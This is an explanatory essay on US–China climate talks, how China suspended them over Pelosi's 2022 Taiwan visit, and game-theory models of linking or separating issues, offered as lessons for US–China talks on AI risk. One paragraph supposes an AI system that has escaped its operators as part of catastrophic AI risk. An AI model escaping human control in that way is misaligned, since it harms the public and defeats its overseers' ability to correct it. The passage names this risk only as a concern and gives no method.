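# US–China climate talks, Taiwan, and what their suspension and return suggest for talks on AI risk

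## Shared global problems, Taiwan and the idea of keeping issues apart

The United States and China emit more greenhouse gases than any other countries. Between 2021 and 2025, their governments maintained a standing channel for official contact on climate change, with named people responsible for it, though the contact was interrupted at times. On 5 August 2022, China suspended the climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. The talks resumed in stages from November 2022 and led to a joint climate statement in November 2023, named after the Sunnylands estate in California. The United States ended the talks in 2025 for its own reasons.

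The United States and China held their first official meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva in May 2024 and resumed talks in 2026, with the dispute over Taiwan still unsettled. Their climate talks are relevant to the AI talks because they offer evidence on whether two rivals can keep working on a shared danger while they quarrel over something else.

### The dispute over Taiwan

Taiwan is a democracy of 23.2 million people, and the People's Republic of China has never governed it. According to *Taiwan* (2026), a US Congressional Research Service briefing, Japan took the island from the Qing empire in 1895 and held it until 1945, when the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took control. In 1949 the Communist Party won a civil war and founded the People's Republic in Beijing, and the Republic of China's government retreated to Taiwan. Martial law there ended in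 1987, and voters have elected the president directly since 1996.

*The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era*, a white paper the Chinese government published in August 2022, argues that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times" and that the civil war produced a political confrontation but did not divide the country's sovereignty. It calls reunification indispensable to China's "rejuvenation" and a historic mission of the Communist Party. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 forbids the state to let Taiwan secede "under any name or by any means". Xi Jinping, China's president, says he will strive for peaceful reunification but will never promise to renounce force. Because China's leaders have tied the party's mission to Taiwan, they have little room to bargain over it.

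Under Beijing's one-China *principle*, there is one China, Taiwan is part of it, and the government in Beijing represents the whole. Washington's one-China *policy* is narrower and deliberately vague. The United States has recognised Beijing as China's sole legal government since 1979, but it only "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan, without endorsing it, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025). Washington deals with Taiwan through a nonprofit corporation, the American Institute in Taiwan, whose Taipei office does much of the work of an embassy.

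US arms sales to Taiwan are a long-standing grievance for Beijing. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 directed the United States to make available the weapons Taiwan needs for "a sufficient self-defense capability", but left open whether American forces would defend the island. In a 1982 joint communiqué with Beijing, the Reagan administration said that it did not "seek to carry out a long-term policy of arms sales" and intended to reduce them gradually. Before the communiqué was released, American officials assured Taipei that Washington had not agreed to set an end date for the sales or to consult Beijing before making them. Each government can therefore cite a text that supports its position. The sales have continued, and between 2015 and mid-2025 the executive branch notified Congress of more than $28 billion worth, according to Congressional Research Service figures in the Taipei Times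 (2025).

Visits also cause trouble, because Beijing objects to anything that makes Taiwan's unofficial relationship with Washington look official. During the 1995–96 crisis, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan to protest Taiwanese President Lee Teng-hui's trip to the United States, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Confrontation over Taiwan*.

When Xi received President Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, he called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries. He warned that mishandling it would lead to clashes and put "the entire relationship in great jeopardy", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). His wording covers all dealings between the two governments, including those on climate and AI.

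### Global commons issues

A global commons issue is a problem whose harm crosses borders, so no country can fully protect itself by acting alone. Climate change is the standard example. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost while every country shares the benefit.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose there are two countries, and when either one practises restraint, it loses 3 units and both countries gain 2 units each. The table shows the net result for each country.

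| | Country B restrains | Country B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Country A restrains | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| Country A does not | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Both countries prefer joint restraint (1 each) to none (0 each). Yet whatever B does, A gains one unit by not restraining itself, getting 2 instead of 1 if B restrains itself and 0 instead of −1 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so if both governments follow their own interest, neither restrains itself (the bottom right-hand corner). If *b* is the benefit of one country's restraint to each country and *c* is its cost to the country that restrains itself, this problem arises whenever *c* is larger than *b* but smaller than 2*b*.

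Two things can weaken it, and the first is a local benefit. If cutting coal also gives a country cleaner air worth 1.5 units, the country gains from restraint even when the other side does nothing. China had such a motive before the 2015 Paris climate agreement. In *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, Wang and Bland trace China's first steps to reduce coal use to an air pollution crisis at home.

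The other is repetition. If the two countries face the same choice year after year, each can show restraint until the other cheats, then stop. Cheating then brings 2 units once and nothing afterwards, while continued restraint brings 1 unit every year. If one unit next year is worth δ today, restraint is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, which is at least 2 when δ is at least one half. Cooperation can therefore hold between governments that care enough about the future, expect the arrangement to last and can see what the other is doing. A channel between them helps with the last two conditions.

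Some people see the same structure in catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A pathogen designed with AI, or a system that had escaped its operators, would not stay in the country where it originated. A government that slows its own developers for safety bears the burden of the delay, while other countries share the protection. Chinese leaders use some of this language. In the September 2026 account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi told Trump that the two countries should jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that it must stay under human control. Two months later he called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, as AsiaOne reported in *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). He raised Taiwan at both meetings. The comparison with climate has limits, not least because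 governments also want advanced AI for military and commercial advantage.

### Linkage and insulation

The payoff table treats climate as the only issue between the two countries. Governments deal with each other on many issues at once, and they can make cooperation on one depend on the other side's conduct on another, which is called linkage. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) uses two-by-two games like the one above to distinguish linkage that one side imposes by coercion or threat from linkage that benefits both.

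Mutually beneficial linkage can make a deal possible where none existed. Suppose A wants a concession that is worth 3 units to A but would leave B 1 unit worse off, and B wants a different concession from A on the same terms. Each government will refuse the other's request on its own, but if they trade the two concessions, each comes out 2 units ahead. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, based their case for linkage on such exchanges, but observed that most of the well-known proposals of their day came from countries that wanted to use a strong position on one issue as leverage on others. Economists have since applied the idea to the environment. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, examine joint negotiations on an environmental problem and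 an economic one as a remedy for free-riding.

Stopping climate cooperation is an odd threat because it also hurts the government that carries it out. In the table, both countries fall from 1 to 0. The threat makes sense for a government that cares much more about the other issue, or that expects the other side to miss the cooperation more. Suspending talks is also easy to reverse, unlike killing a hostage, and Stein noted that whether a threatened act is reversible affects how credible the threat is.

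It also matters whether the issues belong together. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate*, examined how new knowledge leads governments to redefine problems and so link them. He drew on a distinction between "substantive" linkage, which rests on a real connection between the issues, and "tactical" linkage, which negotiators use for bargaining. Climate has a substantive connection to trade in solar panels but not to Taiwan, at least from Washington's side. Beijing sees it differently, and at the White House in September 2026 Xi described careful handling of Taiwan as the way to "lay a solid foundation" for cooperation generally.

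How well linkage works in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, called the empirical results mixed. He cites Tomz, who found little support for the idea that creditors get governments to repay debts by threatening their trade, and Davis, who found that linkage within global trade organisations had sped up the opening of agricultural markets.

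Insulation, the opposite policy, means keeping talks on one issue going whatever happens in a dispute over another. Economists have studied a similar policy called "ringfencing", which puts each issue into a separate agreement. In the model in *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2023), countries can leave an agreement at any time, the value of future cooperation is uncertain, and a change for the worse can drive a country out. Ringfencing does better than linkage under those conditions. A 2019 version, *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements*, states that the uncertainty has to be large enough for this result to hold. Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) helps to explain the danger of linkage. In its model, punishments are linked across different games, so a breach in one can cause cooperation to collapse in another. The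 prospect of a wider collapse discourages cheating, but linking the issues also allows a quarrel over one to spread to others.

These models describe agreements, and a channel for talks is a looser arrangement. The more important difficulty for US–China relations is that both governments must agree to keep issues apart, while either can link them by refusing to meet until it gets what it wants on another issue. Musgrave's cases from the Nixon administration show how much depends on who controls the agenda. Between 1969 and 1972 Nixon won limits on Japanese textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. He had similar leverage over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, but resisted pressure to link security and trade there. Nixon could choose whether to link issues because his partners were much weaker. No American president has that choice with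 China, so when John Kerry, the US climate envoy from 2021, argued that climate could be kept separate from other disputes, Beijing could refuse.

### Climate cooperation from 2013 to 2020

The previous decade gave Kerry some grounds for hope. The two countries had worked together on the environment since the 1990s, but their formal channel on climate began on 13 April 2013, when they announced a Climate Change Working Group. In their *Joint China-US Statement on Climate Change* (2013), published in China Daily, they called for "large-scale cooperative action" and hoped to set an example to the world. Todd Stern, the US climate envoy, and Xie Zhenhua, a vice chairman of China's main planning agency and later Kerry's counterpart, led the group jointly and reported to the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a regular high-level meeting of the two governments, according to the list of results from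 its July 2013 session in China Daily (2013).

Much of the work was practical. That July the U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2014) launched five joint initiatives, including one on emissions from heavy-duty vehicles. *Cooperating for the Climate* (Lewis, 2023) examines the wider set of international technical partnerships in China's clean energy sector that existed alongside the diplomacy.

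The high point came in Beijing in November 2014, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi issued a joint announcement on climate change. In it, China previewed its target of peaking carbon emissions around 2030. Wang and Bland attribute the announcement to quiet diplomacy, mainly by Kerry, then secretary of state, and Xie, who took care that each government could present it as a win at home. The two presidents issued another statement in 2015, ahead of the Paris Agreement, under which countries submit national climate pledges. Wang and Bland say these joint commitments pushed China to strengthen its pledge and accept transparency rules, and that the momentum helped the Paris conference succeed. It is hard to tell how much of this China would have done anyway, since it had domestic reasons to burn less coal.

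Taiwan was in dispute throughout these years, but the only break over Taiwan in Wang and Bland's thirty-year history came in August 2022. A change of government in Washington ended the first period of close cooperation. Trump took office in 2017, announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and let the official climate dialogue lapse. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020. Some cooperation survived below the national level, notably between China and California, which had signed a memorandum with the Chinese planning agency in 2013.

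Cooperation in a repeated game depends on the expectation that restraint will continue, and the lapse did lasting damage to that expectation. If one partner may leave after the next election, the other has less future cooperation to protect. When Kerry came to China as climate envoy, Chinese negotiators brought up the American withdrawal from Paris as a cautionary tale.

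## 2021 to July 2022: Washington calls climate a standalone issue and Beijing refuses

President Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, 20 January 2021, and gave Kerry a seat on the National Security Council as climate envoy. The appointment worried some of Biden's other advisers. Shortly before the inauguration, Wright reported in the essay *The risk of John Kerry following his own China policy* that they feared Beijing would offer climate promises in return for American restraint on other disputes. A former Obama administration official told Wright that Chinese diplomacy was "a constant search for leverage" and that Kerry would deliver a load of it "in a wheelbarrow". Wright proposed separating climate from the rest of the relationship, so that Beijing would have less reason to withhold climate cooperation in the hope of concessions. According to Wright, almost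 everyone on Biden's team except Kerry already held this view.

### The exchange of January 2021

Kerry took this position publicly on 27 January, when a reporter at a White House briefing asked how he would get China to negotiate when relations were so poor. Kerry said that disputes including intellectual property theft, market access and the South China Sea would "never be traded for anything that has to do with climate", according to the transcript in CNN's *White House Holds Briefing Before Biden Signs Climate Executive Actions* (2021). He called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said the two countries urgently needed a way to "compartmentalize".

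Kerry promised that Washington would not go quiet on other disputes to get a climate deal, and Washington could keep that promise by itself. It also wanted the climate talks to continue however bad those disputes became, but that required Beijing's consent. His acknowledgment that "some people have been concerned" about such a trade suggests that he had Americans in mind at least as much as the Chinese.

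The next day, a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV read Kerry's words to Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, and asked for a response. Zhao said that climate change was a common challenge and that China was ready to cooperate. But he said cooperation in particular areas depended on the whole relationship, "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill". No country should expect China's support while it "blatantly" interfered in China's domestic affairs (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021). Zhao made no specific threat and didn't specify what concessions China wanted. He asked Washington to "create favorable conditions", which left Beijing free to decide later whether they had been met.

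### From Shanghai to Tianjin

Less than three months later, the two governments had agreed on a joint text. Kerry met Xie in Shanghai on 15 and 16 April, the first visit to China by a senior Biden administration official. He apparently went at China's invitation. Lewis (2021), in *Does the U.S.-China climate statement mean real cooperation ahead*, took this as a sign that Beijing also gave the talks high priority.

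The envoys' statement of 17 April was the two countries' first joint climate statement in more than four years. In the American version, the U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-China Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021), both governments said they intended to prepare long-term strategies for reaching net zero emissions before the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. They also planned to steer investment in developing countries towards low-carbon energy and to reduce their production and use of hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases found in refrigerators and air conditioners. They listed eight areas for further discussion, including clean industry and farming, methane, aviation and shipping. The Chinese version, in the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *China-U.S. Joint Statement Addressing the Climate Crisis* (2021), has the same content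 but names China first.

The Asia Society noted in a review of Biden's first year that the phrase "climate crisis" was new in an official Chinese statement. Most of the rest of the statement was an agenda. Lewis pointed out that the envoys had not set up a regular dialogue like the Obama-era working group, though she thought they had left room for China to raise its targets.

Xi attended Biden's online climate summit on 22 April. The next day, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, stated the condition more explicitly than Zhao had. In a video speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, *Focusing on Cooperation and Managing Differences* (2021), he called climate the "most outstanding" area for cooperation between the two countries. But he said that Washington could not repeatedly challenge China over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong and still expect Chinese help "on issues of its own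 concern". (Xinjiang is the western region where the United States accuses China of genocide against ethnic minorities, which Beijing denies.) He described Taiwan as the most important and sensitive issue. Wang had thus publicly tied cooperation to Taiwan more than a year before Pelosi's visit.

Kerry returned to China at the start of September 2021 for talks with Xie in the northern city of Tianjin. Three of China's most senior officials also spoke to him by video link. One of them, Wang Yi, gave a warning on 1 September that became the best-known statement of the Chinese position. He said the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but if deserts surrounded it, "sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified". *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), the official English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs,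 uses that wording. Reuters gave "very soon" in place of "sooner or later", which made the warning sound more like a threat.

Wang Yi said it was up to the United States to act next and told Kerry to respond to China's "two lists" and "three bottom lines", sets of demands that Beijing had already given Washington. The demands included caution over Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea, according to Caixin's *As China Seeks to Address Bilateral Tensions in Climate Talks, U.S. Balks* (2021).

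The other two officials differed in tone. Yang Jiechi, the Communist Party's top foreign policy official, complained of "erroneous acts" by the United States and said that cooperation had to be "two-way and mutually beneficial", as the ministry recorded in *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021). Vice-Premier Han Zheng focused on carrying out the April statement, according to Xinhua's *Vice-premier meets US climate envoy via video link* (2021). Chinese leaders continued the work on climate even as they warned Kerry.

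Kerry told reporters he had replied that climate was "not ideological" and not a "geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*, Reuters, 2021). He called it "a global, not bilateral, challenge" (Axios, 2021). He had offered to pass on messages about other disputes to the administration but would not negotiate about them himself. He left Tianjin without new commitments or a joint statement (*In China, Kerry Faces Uphill Battle for Climate Change Cooperation*, The Diplomat, 2021).

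### The two arguments

Neither government laid out its argument step by step, but most of the steps appear in statements from 2021. The American argument for keeping climate separate from other disputes went roughly as follows.

1. Greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever they come from.
2. China produces about 30 percent of the world's emissions and the United States about 15 percent, so neither can solve the problem alone. Kerry said that America could "go to zero tomorrow" without solving it.
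3. Each country therefore protects its own people when it works with the other to cut emissions, and neither does the other a favour.
4. Since there is no favour to repay, the talks should continue whatever happens in other disputes.

The third step is the weak one. Both countries are better off if both cut emissions, but each would do better still if the other bore the cost (see the payoff table in the previous section). A government can therefore bargain with its own effort even when both countries face the same danger. A shared danger also does not mean that both governments want the talks equally. If one thinks the other needs them more, it can ask for something in return for taking part.

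The Chinese argument began from the relationship between the two governments.

1. Governments can cooperate on difficult problems only if they have some political trust and treat each other with respect.
2. The United States treats China as a rival and interferes in Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, which Beijing regards as internal affairs.
3. This conduct destroys trust, and a government that behaves in this way has no right to expect help with its own concerns.
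4. Climate cooperation therefore depends on the relationship as a whole, and Washington must act first to repair it.

The third step combines a prediction with a demand. Bad relations can plausibly wear down cooperation even when neither side intends it, because officials stop meeting and politicians at home punish compromise. The images of the greenhouse and the desert fit this prediction, since nobody decides on a frost or a drought. But Beijing controlled whether to keep meeting Kerry, and Wang Yi described that choice as a natural process.

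Chinese officials' descriptions of climate change were also in tension. Zhao called it a challenge for all humanity, whereas Wang Yi, in his April remark about America's "own concern", treated cooperation as help for Washington. If Zhao was right, China would harm itself by withholding cooperation. Li Shuo of Greenpeace made this point to Reuters during the Tianjin talks. He said the whole planet was at stake, beyond the two countries' "oasis and desert", and that "it is soon all going to be desert" without faster joint progress.

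America's record on climate gave Beijing a stronger reason for distrust. Washington had left the Paris Agreement once, and the Asia Society reported that Beijing seriously questioned whether any American climate commitment would last. At the January briefing, a reporter had asked Kerry how he could reassure other countries about this. He replied that markets and private investment would carry the change so far in four years that no later politician could undo it. These doubts are a reason to want firmer climate commitments from Washington, but they don't explain why cooperation should depend on what Washington does about Taiwan.

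### Did American eagerness give Beijing leverage?

Critics in the United States and Taiwan thought that Kerry had weakened his bargaining position by showing how much he wanted a deal. After the Shanghai meeting, an editorial in The Wall Street Journal (2021) predicted that he would "leave no concession unmade in his pursuit of a bad deal". A Taipei Times editorial warned that Washington's eagerness for progress could lead it into a trap. Andrew Erickson of the US Naval War College and Gabriel Collins of Rice University made the fullest case, arguing that Beijing was using the climate talks to turn other countries into "supplicants" and would probably demand compromises on security and technology. Their paper *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen* recommended that the United States and its allies compete instead, by taxing the carbon in Chinese imports until Beijing found it worthwhile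 to make credible commitments.

There is good evidence for the first half of this objection. Kerry had called climate change "existential", which gave Beijing reason to think that Washington would miss the cooperation more. By early 2022 he had visited China three times and held more than 20 online meetings with Xie, at a time when only one other high-level American official had been to China at all, according to the Asia Society. The Chinese readouts of his calls with Wang Yi and Yang recorded that he had requested them. Connor Swank, an analyst who studies official Chinese statements, said in the Taipei Times that Chinese officials were "open, even brazen" about linking climate to other issues.

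It is much harder to show that Beijing got anything for it. At the time, the Biden administration was imposing sanctions on Chinese officials over Hong Kong, stepping up military activity in the South China Sea and increasing its support for Taiwan, as Caixin noted when the Tianjin talks ended. Washington may have made concessions that never became public, but its policy on the disputes Beijing cared about most was moving against Beijing. Kerry's narrow remit probably helped prevent concessions, because he could carry messages about Taiwan but had no authority to offer anything.

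Defenders of the talks could also reply that China had its own reasons to cut emissions. Xi announced the goal of carbon neutrality by 2060 in September 2020, before Biden's election. After the election, he promised that China's coal consumption would peak by 2025 and stopped the building of coal plants abroad, and China ratified the agreement on hydrofluorocarbons. The journalist Echo Xie reported that in January 2022 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that the carbon goals were "not something we are told to do but something that we must do". An official text in China Daily (2023) gives reasons that include China's limited resources and the need to upgrade its economy. Alex Wang, a climate expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Reuters that if Chinese leaders act on climate because it benefits China, tensions with Washington "should not slow Chinese climate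 action".

Erickson and Collins did not accept that Chinese leaders were serious about climate change. They pointed to coal in *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change* (Geall, Peters and colleagues, 2021), a July 2021 exchange in *Foreign Affairs* with three defenders of cooperation. China burned more than four billion tonnes a year, nearly 55 percent of the world's total in 2020, and its emissions rose that year while those of other big industrial economies fell. These figures show that growth came before cutting emissions in 2020, but they are weaker evidence about the decades covered by Xi's 2060 goal.

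Much of this disagreement is easier to settle if one separates China's emissions from its talks with the United States. Beijing could not credibly threaten to burn more coal to punish Washington, because people in Chinese cities would breathe the smoke and China would pay for the fuel. These domestic concerns did not protect the talks, which Beijing could threaten to stop with little loss to itself. If Chinese leaders cared a great deal about the climate, they could keep cutting emissions without Kerry, and if they hardly cared, they would hardly miss the meetings.

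Beijing had something to lose if the talks broke down. The Asia Society observed that Xi wanted to look like a climate leader at home and abroad, and Chinese officials seemed to want credit for their effort. "We have shown our sincerity," Wang Yi told Kerry in September 2021, according to CGTN's *Improved China-U.S. ties needed for climate change cooperation* (2021).

### The Glasgow Declaration

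The talks continued after the warnings in Tianjin. About a week after Kerry left, Xi and Biden discussed climate, among other subjects, in a phone call of roughly 90 minutes, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 16 September 2021* (2021). Kerry and Xie met again in London. On 10 November, during the Glasgow conference, they announced a joint declaration at separate press conferences, according to AP's *U.S. and China agree to framework to tackle climate issues* (2021).

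The sixteen-paragraph *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (World and Japan Database, 2021) goes further than the April statement on several subjects. The table shows its main plans for joint work and the national policies that the two governments listed beside them.

| Subject | Joint work | National policies |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | Improve measurement, exchange policies and do joint research; meet in the first half of 2022 to discuss standards for the fossil fuel and waste sectors and incentives for farmers | The US had announced a methane plan; China would develop one, with COP 27 in November 2022 as the target |
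| Clean power | Compare policies for running grids on large shares of renewable energy, sending power over long distances, generating it close to users and reducing waste | The US aimed for carbon-free electricity by 2035; China would phase down coal use during its 2026–30 plan |
| Forests | Help end illegal deforestation worldwide by enforcing each country's ban on illegal imports | None beyond the existing bans |
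| Cities and regions | Bring local governments into the work, along with companies and researchers | New methane measures below the national level |

The most concrete addition was on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from gas wells, coal mines, landfills and farms. Dialogue Earth's *China and the US give surprise declaration on climate cooperation* noted that China had stayed out of the Global Methane Pledge, which other countries launched on 2 November, but promised Washington its own national methane plan eight days later. *The US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s*, by the think tank E3G, found no new commitments on coal in the declaration. Almost everything else in the text is something the two sides "intend" to do, and neither would face a penalty for failing.

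Kerry and Xie agreed to set up a Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s. It would meet regularly, and its tasks could include technical exchanges, choosing joint projects and bringing in outside experts. The governments could also use it to update each other on their national efforts, consider whether they needed to do more, and review their progress in carrying out the April statement and the declaration. S&P Global (2023) reported a later list of the group's subjects, which covered the energy transition, methane, the reuse of materials, deforestation, and low-carbon states, provinces and cities.

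Joanna Lewis called the Glasgow declaration an "agreement to hold more meetings". Legal Planet's *Making Sense of the US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration* (2021) quoted her but judged it more favorably. It argued that the declaration was an important break from rising tensions and that regular meetings would let each country learn about the other's progress. The working group could have been valuable because it would have given officials a routine way to check what the other side was doing.

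China signed the declaration in November even though the disputes over Taiwan, Hong Kong and the South China Sea were unsettled. Chinese leaders had claimed the right to tie climate to other disputes but had not yet done so. Kerry could reasonably see the signing as evidence that climate was being kept separate in practice. But Beijing had never agreed to keep the issues apart, so the talks were safe only as long as it chose not to carry out its warning.

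The working group was slow to start. The envoys had set no date for its first meeting and no rules for making decisions. They met again on 24 May 2022 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Kerry told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by KION, that they were close to agreeing on the group's structure and decision-making rules, and that coal would be a central subject. He also mentioned "finishing touches" in a Jiemian News interview, *China-US climate change cooperation holds optimistic future*. Global Times' *China, US climate envoys meet in Davos amid tensions* (2022) reported that Chinese experts saw room for cooperation but warned that American climate policy was inconsistent.

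At the start of June the group still did not formally exist. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 1 June 2022* (2022) reported that Byford Tsang of E3G suggested judging it by whether it led to new methane measures in both countries, above all China's promised national plan. Nobody could apply that test in 2022, because Beijing suspended the climate talks in August, before the group first met.

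## August to November 2022: Beijing suspends the climate talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

Beijing had four months to plan its response to Pelosi's visit. On 6 April 2022, a Japanese broadcaster reported that she would travel to Taiwan, and the next day Wang Yi called the idea a "malicious provocation". Pelosi then caught COVID-19 and postponed the trip. On 19 July, the Financial Times reported that she would go in August, and China's foreign ministry threatened countermeasures within two days, according to *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao et al., 2025). The study was a joint project of the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a think tank affiliated with the Chinese government. Each institute interviewed a dozen or more policymakers and analysts in its own country.

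Much of the later quarrel was about whether Biden could have stopped Pelosi. A president has no authority to forbid the Speaker of the House, who belongs to a separate branch of government, to travel. On 20 July, Biden told reporters that the military thought the trip was "not a good idea right now" and that he did not know its status. Some of the American interviewees thought he could have tried to dissuade her but did not want to use up political capital on an attempt that would probably fail when he needed her help in Congress. The Chinese interviewees disagreed among themselves about how much influence he had.

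Biden and Xi spoke by phone on 28 July. Some Chinese interviewees believed the call would not have happened unless the two leaders had agreed that Pelosi would not go to Taiwan. If anyone in Xi's circle believed this too, her arrival five days later must have looked like a broken promise.

Pelosi landed in Taipei on 2 August and left the next day. She was the most senior American official to visit in 25 years, according to *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022). Beijing objected to the form of the visit as well as her rank. Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin complained that she had flown in on a US military aircraft and described the trip as official (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*, 2022).

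China immediately announced military exercises for 4 to 7 August in six zones around Taiwan, later added a seventh, and declared its operations complete on 10 August, according to *Tracking the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis*, a day-by-day record by CSIS, a Washington think tank. On 4 August, Chinese forces fired 11 missiles by China's and Taiwan's count and nine by Japan's. Japan estimated that at least four flew over Taiwan, which had never happened before, and five landed in waters where Japan claims exclusive economic rights. From 2 to 8 August, an average of nearly 26 Chinese military aircraft a day entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone, where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft, up from about three a day earlier in the year. Beijing also blocked thousands of Taiwanese food products and stopped selling Taiwan natural sand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China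 Punishes Taiwan for Pelosi's Visit*.

Washington tried to lower the tension by postponing a test of a Minuteman III intercontinental missile. Chinese interviewees told Scobell and colleagues that they did not recognise the delay as a signal until Americans pointed it out at a Track II meeting, an unofficial gathering of experts from both countries. The foreign ministry knew about the delay much sooner, by 5 August, when a reporter raised it at a press conference. The spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, replied that a responsible country would have stopped Pelosi (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on August 5, 2022*, 2022).

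### The eight countermeasures

That evening, the ministry published a list of eight contacts with the United States that it was cancelling or suspending. The table lists them in the same order as *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022).

| Contact | Action | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Theater Commanders Talk | Cancelled | A phone call between regional military commanders |
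| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | A working meeting between defence officials |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings | Cancelled | Talks on avoiding accidents between the two militaries at sea |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | Returning people who were in a country illegally |
| Legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended | Help with each other's criminal cases |
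| Cooperation against transnational crime | Suspended | Police work across borders |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | Suspended | Work against illegal drugs |
| Talks on climate change | Suspended | The channel between Kerry and Xie, including the planned working group |

The words "cancelled" and "suspended" may distinguish kinds of contact more than degrees of severity, although "cancelled" sounds harsher. The Chinese text, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute reproduces in *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), uses *quxiao* (cancel) for events, namely a phone call and two sets of meetings. It uses *zanting* (suspend) mostly for continuing work, such as returning migrants or sharing evidence.

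The word "suspension" implied that the climate talks could resume, as Yao Lixia of the National University of Singapore concluded in an interview with S&P Global (2022) four days after the announcement. But Beijing gave no date for resuming them, and the list contained no conditions.

The military cancellations were also narrower than they first appeared. John Kirby, the White House spokesman on national security, said that some military channels remained open. *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing's Military Action Around Taiwan* (Xue, 2022) quotes an email from Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, who described the cancelled talks, which were lower-level, as more scripted and better at building mutual understanding over time. Stokes said that several high-level channels survived, including those between Biden and Xi and between their senior foreign policy advisers.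 Beijing thus kept the contacts it would need most in a crisis.

Beijing suspended cooperation on five subjects. Climate was the only one that did not concern policing or migration, and the one for which the Biden administration had most openly asked for special treatment.

### What stopped and what continued

The main practical loss was the first meeting of the working group that Kerry and Xie had announced in Glasgow. Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society said in Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi's Taiwan visit* that the meeting was "quite imminent" and would probably have taken place in September. The likely subjects included methane, clean electricity and forests, which were thought to be American priorities, and action by cities, which China had pushed for. Xie similarly told Hou (2022), in *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says*, that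 the two joint statements of 2021 had been about to enter their implementation phase.

Woodroofe thought the group's format was its strength. Kerry and Xie would oversee it, but technical specialists would lead several streams of work, so that both sides could "concretely see the benefits of cooperation". If he was right, Beijing suspended the talks just before Chinese agencies had much reason to value them. A group that had already helped Chinese officials find methane leaks or run their grids might have had defenders inside the government.

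The scope of the suspension was also unclear. Mo Zhengchun of the Innovative Green Development Program, a Chinese think tank, told S&P Global that it might cover only Kerry and Xie or extend to universities and research institutes. Another analyst expected that even exchanges with Chinese state-owned companies and industry associations could pause. Such uncertainty can stop contacts that nobody has banned, because cautious officials and researchers will wait for instructions.

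Experts disagreed about how much the suspension would hurt wider climate efforts. Li Shuo of Greenpeace expected "more turbulent politics" at COP27, the UN climate conference in Egypt that November. John Podesta, a former Obama adviser who would later succeed Kerry as envoy, told E&E News that other countries would keep trying to make progress, but that negotiation became much harder without serious dialogue between the two largest emitters. Alex Hacbarth of E3G and Bernice Lee of Chatham House were less worried, arguing in Climate Home News that both countries would keep cutting emissions out of self-interest. *On China, US and Climate, Action, Not Talk Is Key* (Borenstein and Larson, 2022), an Associated Press article, also reported that some experts hoped domestic action already under way would matter more than the missing talks.

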